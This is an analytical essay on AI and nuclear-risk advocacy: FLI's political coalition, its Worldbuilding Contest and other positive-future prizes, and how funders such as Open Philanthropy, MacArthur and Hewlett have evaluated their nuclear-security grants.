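FLI's answer is yes, and a reasonable argument supports it. A union can oppose superintelligence without believing that it risks human extinction. Superintelligence could, more or less by definition, do every intellectual job better than a person, which gives the union its own reason to want it stopped. A church may object to machines that take the place of friends, teachers and parents. Evangelical leaders signed the 2025 statement itself, so at least some of these allies have endorsed the main demand and not only the clauses about children.

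Politicians have begun to support advocacy groups' calls for limits on AI. At an FLI assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders told nearly 300 people that he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day. After the midterms, FLI announced that the pro-human movement was winning.

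Sceptics would reply that the allies can each get what they want without FLI getting anything. Parents may be satisfied with a law on chatbots, and unions with severance pay and a say in how employers use AI. Once they have those, they have less reason to spend another year lobbying for a ban. A governor can give a family-values group measures like Florida's counselling course and reporting form without regulating AI developers.

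Much of the anger that helped candidates in November was about data centres. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* reports that voters backed restrictions or rejected new projects in 44 of the 45 local and state ballots with complete counts. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, points out in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only changed approval or zoning rules. Voters were mostly worried about noise, electricity bills and the environment. A company that loses a site in Ohio can build in another state or abroad. Among newly elected politicians, support for a pause came mainly from progressives.

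The assembly also showed how little the allies agree on. Sanders wanted Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon, who spoke next, wanted to cut off exchanges of chips and knowledge with China and expel Chinese nationals from American labs. A ban on superintelligence needs China's cooperation, since otherwise Mike Johnson, the House speaker, can easily answer that a moratorium would let China win. Bannon's supporters might object to a treaty with Beijing more than they object to the AI companies.

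The coalition looks strong enough to win testing before release, legal liability and better protection for children, and some of those rules would also make it easier to control more dangerous systems later. It doesn't yet look strong enough to win a ban on superintelligence. FLI's best chance is the argument about jobs, because it gives millions of people a selfish reason to support a ban. The advertisements in Michigan and North Carolina said that machines shouldn't replace people, but they didn't mention that FLI wants to prohibit the machines that could.

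## Prizes and grants for positive futures

FLI ran advertisements warning voters about what AI might take away from them. It also pays people to describe a future with advanced AI that they would like to live in, though it spends much less on this than on the advertisements.

A positive-future project is a prize, grant or programme that pays people to describe or build a desirable future, not just warn of a bad one. "Slaughterbots" doesn't count because it was purely a warning. Ordinary safety research doesn't count either, because a researcher who learns to detect deception in an AI system makes it safer but doesn't work out what people should use it for.

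The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives the Future of Life Award to little-known people who helped to prevent a disaster. It has honoured at least 18 people since 2017, according to its *Communications* page. The first award went to Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who refused to approve the launch of a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis. He had died in 1998, so his family accepted the $50,000. The award may encourage other people to be brave, but it rewards past actions and doesn't require winners to describe a future.

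### Why campaigners fund them

Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova, who ran the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) first contest of this kind, explained their reasons in *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). Aguirre compared society to a parent, who has to imagine their child being run over in order to prevent it, but who will miss the child's opportunities if they imagine nothing else. He thinks a society also needs goals, even if it never quite reaches them.

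Concrete descriptions of the future also raise questions that general statements leave out. Most people could agree that self-driving cars would be useful. But a story about someone riding home drunk in one makes the reader ask who owns the car and whether it reports on its passengers, and people may disagree about the answers.

FLI had already got one idea this way. In 2019 it brought 40 or 50 people together to imagine a future world, and they came up with AI assistants that have a legal duty to act in their user's interest, as a doctor or lawyer does. Aguirre says the idea led to two published papers, and he doubts he would have thought of it otherwise.

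Hopeful visions of the future might also attract people whom fear puts off. The Future of Life Institute said in *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes* that it wanted collaborators from outside its usual network, especially artists and writers. It also worried that vivid pictures of disaster lead people to oppose a technology altogether, however unlikely the harm. A picture of the benefits would give them a reason to tolerate some risk.

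### The Worldbuilding Competition

Worldbuilding is what novelists do when they invent the history, politics and technology behind a story. FLI opened its contest on 1 January 2022 and asked for a version of the real world in 2045. Entrants had to accept these conditions, which are on the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* page:

- Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has existed for at least five years.
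- Technology is advancing rapidly, and AI is transforming one sector after another.
- The United States, the EU and China have kept a steady but uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are rising quickly.
- There have been no major wars or other global catastrophes.
- The world isn't dystopian, and its future looks bright.

Entrants therefore had to explain how people had built AGI and survived, and couldn't describe a world that had decided not to build it. For each year from 2022 to 2045, they had to invent two events and one statistic, such as a rise in GDP. They also wrote two short stories about a day in somebody's life, answered 14 questions and made a piece of art, music or video.

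Some questions were hard to answer in vague, optimistic terms. Entrants had to give the life expectancy of the richest 1% and the poorest 20% in their world, explain how it had avoided an AI arms race, and say which human rights governments respected less than in 2022.

The first prize was $20,000. There were two second prizes of $10,000, five of $2,000 and ten of $1,000, and the judges could add up to five more of up to $2,000. If individuals won every prize, the total would be at most $70,000. FLI paid teams more so that people wouldn't lose too much by sharing, and a team of five got double. Teams of five could therefore have won up to $140,000 in total, the figure given in IEEE Spectrum's article *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022). FLI mostly advertised "up to $100,000".

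The contest drew 144 entries from 352 people in 44 countries. After a first review, the best entries would go to a panel of judges (Jones 2022, *FLI April 2022 Newsletter*). The judges were to pick 20 finalists, let the public comment online for a month, and consider the comments when ranking them. There were 18 ranked prizes, so nearly every finalist could expect some money.

### What the winners imagined

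Mako Yass, a programmer in Auckland, won first prize with a world called "To Light". The Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* podcast episode about it describes a medicine that cures most diseases and greatly extends life, which dove-shaped drones deliver for free. In this world, people can move their minds into a stronger form and live indefinitely. Everyone owns an equal share of humanity's future resources, and some people have moved to huge structures around the sun.

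Yass also described how the world got there. Researchers test AI systems before release to find out what the systems really intend and expect. In one example, a team reports that a new system expects humans to be extinct within 50 years of its release. The shock leads governments to form a global alliance, and the alliance's best researchers build a safe AGI in secure virtual spaces.

His world still has a conflict, because some people refuse the medicine and choose to age and die. Yass thinks a good future must leave room for them, but also that each death is a tragedy.

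CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) summarises a very different world, for which a team of Cambridge researchers shared second prize. In it, a supercomputer under Antarctica coordinates regional AI systems that run much of public administration. Most people rarely notice these systems and deal instead with friendly "Avatars", which work as teachers, doctors and diplomats. A new UN agency checks that the central system takes account of values from many cultures. The researchers attribute the safe arrival of AGI mostly to a large increase in funding for alignment research from the late 2020s.

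The other finalists disagreed just as much. Rebecca Rapple of Portland, Oregon, imagined one AGI connected directly to nearly every human brain. People trust it because it has declared its love for every soul, but they don't control it. A team from Nairobi imagined more than a thousand AGIs, raised like human children and with rights of their own. In *Here are the finalists from FLI’s $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, Wagner describes his own entry, in which governments use prediction markets to make better decisions before anybody builds superintelligence.

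This supports the claim that concrete pictures expose disagreements. All these people could have signed a statement in favour of beneficial AI, yet many readers would find at least one of their worlds horrifying. The contest did much less to settle these disagreements, since FLI published the worlds side by side without endorsing any.

### What became of the entries

In 2023 FLI interviewed the creators of eight of the worlds for a podcast series, *Imagine A World*. The episode on "To Light" had 78 plays on the hosting site Zencastr about two years after its release. Most listeners probably used Spotify, Apple or YouTube, so the real audience was larger. FLI had also talked of working with screenwriters to turn the winning worlds into films, but no film seems to have followed.

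FLI had also hoped to find policies worth advocating, but it doesn't appear to have published a list of any that came from the entries. Entrants had to assume that AGI had arrived and things had gone well, a premise FLI has since changed its mind about. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre, FLI's chief executive, argues that people should "close the gates" on AGI and superintelligence and build more limited tools instead.

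The contest was not necessarily a mistake. Aguirre may have changed his mind partly because such futures are so hard to reach. But the entries are now of little use as goals for FLI's campaigns, and FLI no longer needs to persuade people to accept some risk from AGI.

### Did the rules make the stories too easy?

Many readers of the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that the conditions contradicted each other. They expected that within five years of AGI, superintelligence would have followed and the balance of power between countries would have collapsed. One of the organisers replied that a fast transition wasn't certain. Forecasters on Metaculus then gave about a 20% chance that the step from AGI to superintelligence would take more than five years. Those odds are a fair defence of the scenario as fiction, but a weaker one if it is supposed to guide policy.

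Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, made the more useful criticism that writers of happy AI futures can go wrong by assuming that AI is easy to control. He imagined asking people in January 2020 for hopeful stories about Covid. They would have written about a virus that spread slowly and masks that worked unusually well, and a government that planned from those stories would have ordered lockdowns too weak to work. He recommended that writers stay realistic about the facts nobody can change, and let people do very difficult things in response.

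Some entrants shared the worry about realism. One said on the Future of Life Institute podcast that it was "extremely contrived" for AGI to arrive as fast as it did in his story and for people to handle it carefully enough to survive. Wagner admitted that he had made political reform look almost effortless. He was surprised that many entrants wrote so gloomily about corporations and climate change but barely noticed that controlling AI might be hard.

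A harsher critic called the contest propaganda, saying that FLI had decided in advance that the future must sound familiar and pleasant. Another commenter answered that plans for ambitious companies also start as unlikely stories. A rocket company's founders might describe a colony on Mars before launching anything, and the description helps them decide what to build first. The comparison holds if someone goes on to work toward the futures described in the contest entries.

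Vagueness is a related problem. Yass was precise about the shape of his drones but said he didn't know exactly how the equal shares in humanity's future resources would work, which is the part a government would need. FLI limited most answers to 250 words, though, which is too few to design a world economy.

### FLI's later contests and grants

FLI later funded work on narrower questions. In 2024 it offered $15,000 each for papers on how AI would affect goals such as reducing poverty and improving health, and for designs of global institutions to govern AI. It also offered up to $4 million for work on preventing AI from concentrating power in a few hands. Narrow questions make vague answers easier to spot. For example, a researcher who proposes an international AI inspectorate has to say who pays the inspectors and what happens when a country refuses to let them in. But this work is closer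 to ordinary policy research and is unlikely to inspire many people who don't already read policy papers.

The Future of Life Institute also supports religious groups in describing their hopes and concerns about AI. It argues that religious views are largely missing from discussions of AI strategy, even though most people in the world belong to a traditional religion. It says it will work with these groups to resist AI's harms as well as realise its benefits.

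Some of the results are warnings, such as a Buddhist essay the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published in January 2025, which told readers to beware of a future of effortless satisfaction. An evangelical writer argued in September 2026 that people could turn AI into a tool that serves human flourishing, in line with Protestant ideas about work. FLI can learn from essays like these which benefits believers would welcome, and endless leisure may not be one of them. The programme also helps FLI politically, because FLI needs churches in its coalition against superintelligence. That gives FLI a reason to prefer religious writers who distrust the AI companies.

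The larger creative contests that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) has run since 2022 have rewarded persuasive work. *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024) was for the best material explaining superintelligence and its risks. More than 180 people or teams entered, and nine judges awarded a grand prize of $20,000 and five prizes of $10,000. It attracted more entries than the Worldbuilding Competition with a similar amount of money, probably because making one video or artwork takes less time than inventing 24 years of history. A later contest, *Keep The Future Human*, offered more than $100,000 for creative media that spread the ideas in Aguirre's essay, so entrants could describe a good future only if it was one FLI had already chosen.

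### The Foresight Institute and the Future of Life Foundation

The Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit founded in 1986 to promote nanotechnology, runs a programme called Existential Hope. The philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord introduced the term in 2015 as the counterpart of existential risk. It means the chance of an event that would make humanity's long-term future far better.

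In 2026 the programme ran its own worldbuilding challenge, with $5,000 for the best world and five $1,000 prizes for categories such as best institution and most inspiring vision. Anyone 16 or over could enter after taking a free 90-minute online course. FLI's contest favoured people with the time and skill for a long entry, while Foresight's was open to beginners, who are less likely to invent a useful policy but may learn more from the exercise.

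The Future of Life Foundation, which FLI set up in 2022, tries to build parts of a better future directly by starting new organisations. These include the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, which studies how to measure and reduce dangers from AI, and Wise Ancestors, which works to preserve the genetic diversity of threatened species. Of the two, only Wise Ancestors is clearly a positive-future project. Starting an organisation costs far more than running a contest, but it can keep working on an idea for years, and outsiders can see whether it does.

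### N Square and Horizon 2045

Nuclear campaigners have tried something similar. Five large funders, including the MacArthur Foundation and the Ploughshares Fund, started N Square as a two-year experiment because they thought the nuclear field was small, isolated and short of new ideas. N Square was still running eight years later, when it reviewed its work in *After Eight* (2023).

N Square began by giving small grants to unusual projects, then decided that scattered grants wouldn't change how the field worked. It switched to a fellowship in which nuclear experts spent about nine months designing projects with game designers, film-makers and others. By 2023 the fellowship had 122 fellows. Their projects included a platform for analysing public data on security threats, which raised $150,000 in early investment, and a nine-metre inflatable mushroom cloud that stood in Times Square for a week.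 Another was a four-episode YouTube series, with nearly 40,000 views in total, in which nuclear experts got increasingly drunk while telling stories about the bomb.

Few of these projects described a better future, but Horizon 2045 does. N Square launched it in 2019 with the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Rhode Island School of Design, and it aims for a complete prohibition of nuclear weapons by 2045. Its staff have written five scenarios for how the weapons might be eliminated. They also mapped the beliefs and incentives that keep the weapons in place. For example, people who study political power can start at one point on the map and supporters of deterrence at another, and each can follow the links to the other's concerns. A UN training institute asked to use the map to teach future delegates.

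N Square was unusually frank about its failures:

- It paid outsiders to evaluate its work, then stopped, and was left with anecdotes and surveys as evidence of its effect.
- It moved on to new activities too quickly. Some fellows felt that support disappeared when the programme ended, and experts who had given advice rarely heard what came of it.
- It tried to hand the fellowship over to another organisation and concluded that nobody else had the right mix of skills.
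- It couldn't change the funding and management of nuclear organisations enough for fellows to use what they had learned.

The first failure matters most because it makes the others hard to measure. The funders chose not to set specific targets because they thought nobody knew what innovation in this field would look like. That was reasonable for a two-year experiment but harder to defend after eight years. N Square also said it never expected to have a direct, attributable effect on nuclear arsenals, only on the people who work on them, but it could have tracked whether those people worked differently afterwards.

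### Does hope work better than fear?

Psychologists have tested fear much more thoroughly than hope. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined results from 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. In a typical experiment, one group got a frightening message and another got a milder message or none. The frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who got one scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was larger when the message also told people about something effective they could do. The paper found no circumstances in which fear backfired.

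Most of those experiments dealt with personal health, where a frightened person can act alone, for example by quitting smoking, whereas a single voter can't stop a company from building superintelligence. Climate change is a closer comparison, because it is also large, partly remote and mostly up to governments. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) tested 11 ways of motivating 59,440 people in 63 countries. Frightening and depressing information made people 12.1% more willing to share a climate message online. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most, but by only 2.6%. None of the 11 made people work harder at a tedious task that paid for real trees, and several made them do less.

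*Functions of Utopia* (Fernando and colleagues, 2018) contains the most relevant experiments on descriptions of a good society. People who had thought about an ideal society reported stronger intentions to criticise and change their own. The effect seemed to depend on comparing the ideal with the present, so a story that only lets readers enjoy the future may do little to strengthen those intentions. The researchers measured intentions, and the climate experiment shows that these can be poor predictors of effort.

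None of these experiments tested messages about AI or nuclear weapons over several years. They give campaigners no good reason to stop warning people, but they suggest that a warning should come with something useful to do. FLI made a different claim in 2022, that people need an attractive vision as well as a solution, and there is much less evidence for that.

### Cost and results

The $100,000 purse was less than 0.03% of what FLI gave in grants in 2022, so it could hardly have affected FLI's other work. The entrants' time was worth more than the prize money. If each of the 352 people spent 40 hours (an invented figure) on the contest, they gave about 14,000 hours, or roughly seven years of full-time work. Many of them presumably enjoyed it, and some learned about AI safety for the first time. But if FLI mainly wanted policy ideas, it could have paid a few specialists for a year.

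Supporters can reply that new ideas are rare and that a single good one would repay the cost. The AI assistant with a legal duty to its user might be such an idea. An idea may also take a decade to become law, so the lack of measured results isn't proof of failure. But people could defend any project that never achieved anything in the same way, so funders need to decide beforehand what counts as success.

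Persuasion is the easiest effect to test. FLI could randomly assign volunteers to receive a warning about AI, a winning world, both, or an unrelated story. A month later, it could invite everyone to write to their legislator and count the letters. If 5% of those who got only the warning wrote, and 7% of those who got both, FLI would need about 2,200 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $5 a person, the participants would cost about $44,000, less than half the contest's prize money. If adding the hopeful story made no difference, FLI could drop the claim that such stories recruit people and judge the contests only by the ideas they produce.

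A fellowship like N Square's is harder to test because it takes few people. When it has more suitable applicants than places, it could choose among them by lottery and check three years later how many fellows and how many unsuccessful applicants had started a project with someone outside their field. With 122 people in each group, the comparison would reliably detect only a large effect, such as 48% of fellows starting such a project against 30% of unsuccessful applicants.

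## How funders and outsiders assess these choices

A foundation that picks fellows by lottery can measure the fellowship's effect by comparing the fellows with the applicants who weren't chosen. No one can test a treaty campaign this way, because there is only one set of talks on autonomous weapons and it can't be repeated without the campaigners.

People who assess campaigns use four terms that are easy to confuse:

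- **Output:** something the organisation produces, such as a briefing or a conference.
- **Outcome:** a change in what other people do, such as a government joining a treaty.
- **Contribution:** a part in causing an outcome, alongside other causes.
- **Counterfactual impact:** the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the organisation's work.

The events that ICAN's partners held in Ghana were outputs, and Ghana's ratification of the TPNW in 2025 was an outcome. If the events settled some officials' doubts, the partners contributed to the ratification. If Ghana would otherwise have ratified a year later, the partners' counterfactual impact was one extra year of Ghanaian membership.

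Counterfactual impacts don't have to add up to 100%. If the TPNW needed both Austria's diplomats and ICAN's campaigners, it would have failed without either one. Each can then truthfully claim credit for the whole treaty, and a donor who adds up their claims will count it twice.

### Why success is hard to see

Treaties are rare. ICAN has won one in nearly twenty years, and one success isn't enough to tell skill from luck. It is also hard to credit any one group, because many push for the same thing at once and the people who decide seldom explain why. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022), who has led an association of peace and security funders, points out that few politicians would admit that a grassroots campaign had changed their mind on a nuclear treaty.

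The best result may also be that nothing happens. James McKeon, a programme officer at the foundation Carnegie Corporation of New York, told Axios that every day without a nuclear attack could count as a success, though he wanted a more specific measure (*Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*, 2025).

A decade without nuclear war is almost no evidence that work to prevent one succeeded. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, and campaigners and diplomats together halve it (both figures are invented). The chance of a decade without nuclear war rises from 90.4% to 95.1%, so such a decade is only about 1.05 times as likely if the work succeeds as if it achieves nothing.

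Fundraisers use such evidence anyway. In *Forty-five years of building a safer world* (2026), its anniversary page, the nuclear funder Ploughshares contrasts the 56,000 warheads that existed when it started in 1981 with the roughly 12,000 today. It doesn't claim to have caused the fall, but a donor could easily get that impression. It also writes, "We were there for the first test-ban treaties", although the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the first of those in 1963, 18 years before Ploughshares started.

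### What a treaty campaign might be worth

A donor can still attempt an estimate. The simplest version is:

**Deaths prevented per dollar = chance of a treaty × share due to the group × deaths the treaty would prevent ÷ cost**

Suppose a group spends $20 million over ten years on a weapons treaty. The treaty has a 20% chance of coming about, the group deserves a tenth of the credit, and the treaty would prevent 50,000 deaths. The group then prevents 1,000 deaths on average, at $20,000 each. Giving the group a tenth of the credit means assuming that the treaty would have had an 18% chance without it.

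All these numbers are invented, and a reasonable person could pick quite different ones. In the last column below, one input changes at a time while the others stay at their central values.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Cost per death prevented, from low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a treaty | 5% | 20% | 40% | $80,000 to $10,000 |
| Share due to the group | 2% | 10% | 30% | $100,000 to $6,700 |
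| Deaths prevented | 1,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | $1,000,000 to $1,000 |
| Cost | $15 million | $20 million | $25 million | $15,000 to $25,000 |

If the four ranges are independent and equally trustworthy, the number of deaths accounts for about 80% of the uncertainty in the cost of preventing a death, measured on a logarithmic scale. That cost ranges from $125 with every input at its best to $25 million with every input at its worst.

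A donor choosing between two groups that want the same treaty can ignore how many deaths it would prevent, because the number is the same for both. Each group's share of the credit then matters most. Evaluators can learn something about that share by interviewing officials and reading drafts, but they can't learn from interviews how many people a future weapon would have killed. They therefore mostly study a group's contribution, which helps a funder choose among grantees but doesn't help it much in choosing among dangers.

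### Open Philanthropy's bet on FLI in 2016

Most funders have to judge a group before they know what it will achieve. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave FLI $100,000 for general costs and published its reasoning. FLI planned to spend at least $420,000 that year: $150,000 on a two-person news and communications team, $150,000 on another AI safety conference, about $100,000 on its nuclear divestment campaign, and $20,000 on sending people to AI conferences.

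The Puerto Rico conference had convinced Open Philanthropy that FLI had good contacts and values and could get things done. It was less sure that these strengths would help outside AI. FLI had brought attention and credibility to AI risk when it was obscure, but better-known causes, such as nuclear weapons, might need something else.

Open Philanthropy thought a news service could be useful because the press often covered AI risk in a confused and badly informed way. FLI could also offer journalists comments from its well-known advisers. But what FLI had published so far didn't seem likely to improve coverage. Open Philanthropy admitted that this impression might be wrong, since FLI had only just started.

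Open Philanthropy had more doubts about the divestment campaign. FLI's budget included $50,000 to research which companies invested in nuclear weapons, $45,000 for part-time student organisers and $5,000 for incidental costs. ICAN had published research on the industry's financiers in 2012, so FLI might not have needed to spend half the money on this. Open Philanthropy mainly objected to the theory of change, guessing that even a successful divestment campaign would have only a weak link to broader attitudes towards nuclear policy. If the campaign took off, FLI might also struggle to hire people to expand it.

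Open Philanthropy gave FLI $100,000 partly to test its own judgment. It considered nuclear advocacy neglected, and FLI knew many academics and had contacts with effective altruism groups on campuses. A few small wins could prepare FLI for larger efforts. If the campaign failed, Open Philanthropy could use what it learned to avoid a more expensive mistake later.

The funder also thought FLI would probably raise most or all of the money without its help. This was not a major concern, because the other donors were likely to share the funder's priorities and spend whatever they saved on similar things. On that reasoning, the grant's counterfactual impact was mostly on those donors' other projects, which an evaluation of FLI would not cover.

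Open Philanthropy planned to talk to FLI every three to six months for a year and then consider renewing the grant. It wanted to know:

- whether the news page was good, and whether people treated FLI as a source on global catastrophic risks;
- whether the divestment campaign had got into the news;
- whether universities or other investors were considering divestment;
- whether FLI's researchers had changed the discussion at AI conferences.

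The Cambridge city council's vote that April meant that FLI had at least partly succeeded on the question about investors. But the questions tested FLI's ability to run a campaign, not the campaign's value. FLI could have done well on all of them without affecting nuclear policy, the step Open Philanthropy doubted most. The questions still suited a small one-year grant, since $100,000 was unlikely to change nuclear policy in twelve months.

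### MacArthur's $100 million

The MacArthur Foundation spent $100.8 million on nuclear risk between October 2014 and June 2020, in 228 grants to 88 organisations. The programme, Nuclear Challenges, was one of the foundation's "Big Bets", which were large, time-limited programmes reviewed halfway through.

From 2017 the foundation paid the consulting firm ORS Impact to evaluate the programme. Gienapp, Chew and colleagues (2020), in *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis*, describe a theory of change that went roughly like this:

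1. Grantees develop policy ideas, keep officials and experts from rival countries talking, and train people.
2. Officials take more interest in the problem. By 2025 the "nuclear regime", meaning the treaties, rules and habits that restrain nuclear weapons, is stable.
3. By 2030 governments negotiate an agreement to stop producing the enriched uranium and plutonium that bombs need, and to eliminate existing stocks.

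The evaluators asked whether progress so far gave a "line of sight" to the 2025 and 2030 goals, meaning that it made them clearly likely. They also asked whether the theory of change was sound and whether world events still offered opportunities. Over about a year they interviewed grantees, government officials and other experts, surveyed grantees and funders, and analysed what members of Congress said and how they acted on legislation. They also used grantees' reports and data on nuclear materials. They decided that nobody could objectively isolate the effect of a particular set of grants, so they looked for explanations that several sources supported.

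The first step had mostly worked. Grantees had produced many credible proposals, and some had reached senior congressional staff. They had also contributed to several decisions by individual governments. The United States closed a plutonium plant in South Carolina and paid for research into running naval submarines on uranium unusable in bombs. Japan had workable options for its surplus plutonium, and Finland was pursuing long-term storage.

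The second step was going backwards. The United States had left the Iran nuclear deal, the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles and the Open Skies treaty, which lets members fly over each other's territory to observe armed forces. The evaluators concluded that the regime was considerably weaker than when the programme began. The number of nuclear-armed states and the number of warheads hadn't increased, but the evaluators couldn't connect either fact to the grants. On the third step, talks on a worldwide ban on producing bomb material had stalled before formally beginning.

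Gienapp and colleagues call a gain palliative if it slows a decline, stabilising if it stops it, and transformative if it improves the situation. Most of the gains for the regime were palliative. They found no clear path to a stable regime by 2025 unless both world politics and the strategy changed, and no clear path to the agreement planned for 2030.

They suggested that politics might have been too hostile, the theory might have gaps, or their data might be too weak to reveal a connection that existed. They didn't choose between these explanations, so their finding doesn't show that the grants had no effect on the regime.

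MacArthur had also made its targets harder to reach. After Donald Trump's election, it spent more on protecting the regime, which it expected his administration to damage. But it kept the same methods and expected outcomes. A foundation that concludes the situation is getting worse should probably lower its targets or change its plan.

### The decision to leave

MacArthur announced in February 2021 that it would stop funding nuclear work after a final phase of grants. Valerie Chang, who ran its programmes, told Inside Philanthropy (*How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*) that the data, including the views of grantees and experts, had shown no clear way to reach the main goal. The foundation had recently changed presidents, and its lead nuclear programme officer had left for another foundation, so the nuclear work may also have had fewer defenders inside.

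The evaluators listed things MacArthur could still do, such as supporting the NPT, working with Congress and preparing rules for new types of reactor. They did not treat leaving as the obvious next step. In its summary, the MacArthur Foundation warned that the evaluators hadn't assessed the wider nuclear field or the grantees' work in general, and that using the findings to judge either would be a "misuse".

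The final phase cost about $30 million. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, who managed it, wrote that it would focus less on specific policy outcomes and more on strengthening the field. Evaluators conducted 62 interviews over 20 months and rated each of the phase's four parts in the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024).

| Aim | Grants | Progress |
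|---|---|---|
| Bring new people and organisations into the field | $5.5 million | Mixed |
| Challenge the theory of nuclear deterrence | $4.3 million | Some |
| Reduce the security risks of expanding nuclear power to fight climate change | $3.1 million | Some |
| Give flexible support to the field's main organisations | $12.8 million | Good |

On this scale, "mixed" ranks above "some". The best rating went to the aim that a foundation can most easily achieve by giving money. Even so, just under half of the ten grantees had found any money to replace MacArthur's, and most were worried about the future.

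The evaluators counted 63 policies and practices on diversity and inclusion among the grantees working on the first aim, 33 of them new, but this count measures outputs rather than effects. A few grantees said that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave it, because of poor funding and working conditions. The grantees working on deterrence had built a more varied network of researchers. Both they and outside experts thought deterrence theory hadn't fundamentally changed in the two years, which was very little time for such a change.

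The easier targets led to better marks than the Big Bet had received, but they were a weaker measure of whether nuclear war had become less likely. MacArthur's staff concluded from the experience that a foundation should plan its exit from the start, be clear about it, and involve people in the field more when it designs a strategy.

### What the field lost

MacArthur estimated that it had supplied about 45% of philanthropic money for nuclear work, but other estimates vary a lot. Toma's figures, about $15 million out of $47 million a year, imply a share of about a third. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nuclear weapons are an ever present danger* gives almost 60% for a single year, though grants that cover several years can make one year's share look very large. MacArthur's average spending is also uncertain, since Inside Philanthropy puts it at around $20 million a year rather than $15 million.

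According to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, the money had supported research and advocacy centres, major university programmes and some grassroots projects. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington was one of the larger recipients. Tierney wrote to its supporters "with considerable urgency" about what losing the money would mean.

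Toma expected the net loss to be smaller than the headlines suggested. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on catastrophic risks, planned to give about $10 million a year, so the gap after 2023 would be around $5 million. But the new money might not go to the same groups, and several of MacArthur's grantees had few other large funders. She predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain".

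She also thought some organisations should merge or close. In her view, funders sometimes keep a favourite group alive for years with too little money to do much good. A funder's exit could help the field if weak groups close and their staff move to better ones, but the groups that survive may be the ones with the best fundraisers.

### What Hewlett had already learned

The Hewlett Foundation had done something similar on a smaller scale, spending $24.7 million on 128 nuclear security grants from 2008 to 2014 before leaving the field. ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015) assessed what the initiative had achieved. The same firm later evaluated MacArthur's programme.

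Hewlett's evaluators refused to judge its work a success or failure. They argued that campaigners can't plan policy work like a social programme, because they don't know in advance which tactic will work, events can disrupt their plans, and change may take decades. Instead, the evaluators asked where Hewlett had made a difference and where there had been meaningful progress.

They thought Hewlett had contributed most to New START, the American-Russian treaty of 2010. Before Hewlett arrived, the field had many researchers who published separately but few campaigners. Hewlett paid for advocates and communications training, and its grants allowed the Ploughshares Fund to coordinate the campaign to get the treaty through the US Senate. ORS Impact was careful not to call Hewlett the only cause. The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26, six votes more than the required two thirds, so the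 whole campaign was decisive only if at least seven of the 71 would otherwise have voted no. Hewlett paid for only part of that campaign.

Hewlett also helped create a code of conduct for companies that sell nuclear power plants, and build expertise in Turkey and Brazil. These gains are easier to attribute to the foundation because few other funders were involved.

Hewlett had set more than 100 policy targets, many of them unrealistic. It kept aiming for American ratification of the nuclear test-ban treaty after this was no longer politically feasible. Programme officers judged that over 80% of grants had met their targets. They based this mostly on reports by grantees, who had a reason not to admit failure to their funder.

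The evaluators compared policy change to an iceberg, with a treaty as the visible tip and better relationships with officials, stronger alliances and more capable organisations underneath. They recommended that foundations track these smaller changes, which can show within a few years whether a strategy is working.

This is sensible advice, but it makes failure hard to recognise. Some grantees at first told the interviewers that work on US-China relations and agreements within NATO had stalled or failed. When the evaluators asked further questions, they heard about progress "below the surface", such as a more common language between American and Chinese experts. The grantees may have overlooked real gains because they weren't among Hewlett's targets. Or they may have been politely answering a leading question. Of the 35 people interviewed, 22 were grantees, advisers or Hewlett staff.

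MacArthur knew Hewlett's programme well because the two foundations had worked together on nuclear projects. In December 2015, nine months after ORS Impact told Hewlett that it was too focused on the "end game", MacArthur nevertheless adopted a very large goal with a fixed date.

### Was MacArthur's test fair?

Michael Krepon, an arms-control expert whose work MacArthur had funded, criticized the foundation's decision to leave the field. In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, he argued that people measure success by what happens, but in this field what doesn't happen is just as important. MacArthur had bet on ending the production of bomb material and left when the problem persisted. Krepon thought a problem of this size needs steady management, because "Big, important problems resist eradication." He complained that MacArthur's new leaders were now turning to homelessness, which would also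 persist.

Krepon is right that nearly every attempt to prevent a disaster will fail a test that counts only complete success. But his own test is too easy. He counts every year without a terrible outcome as a success for the grants, so they could fail only if the worst happened. When MacArthur began funding this work in 1984, there had already been no nuclear attack since August 1945.

MacArthur says in its defence that it never promised to stay forever. Its Big Bets were ["time-limited by design"](MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*), and it had chosen the goals itself.

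 A foundation that sets a public goal and admits it won't reach it is more honest than one that quietly changes the goal.

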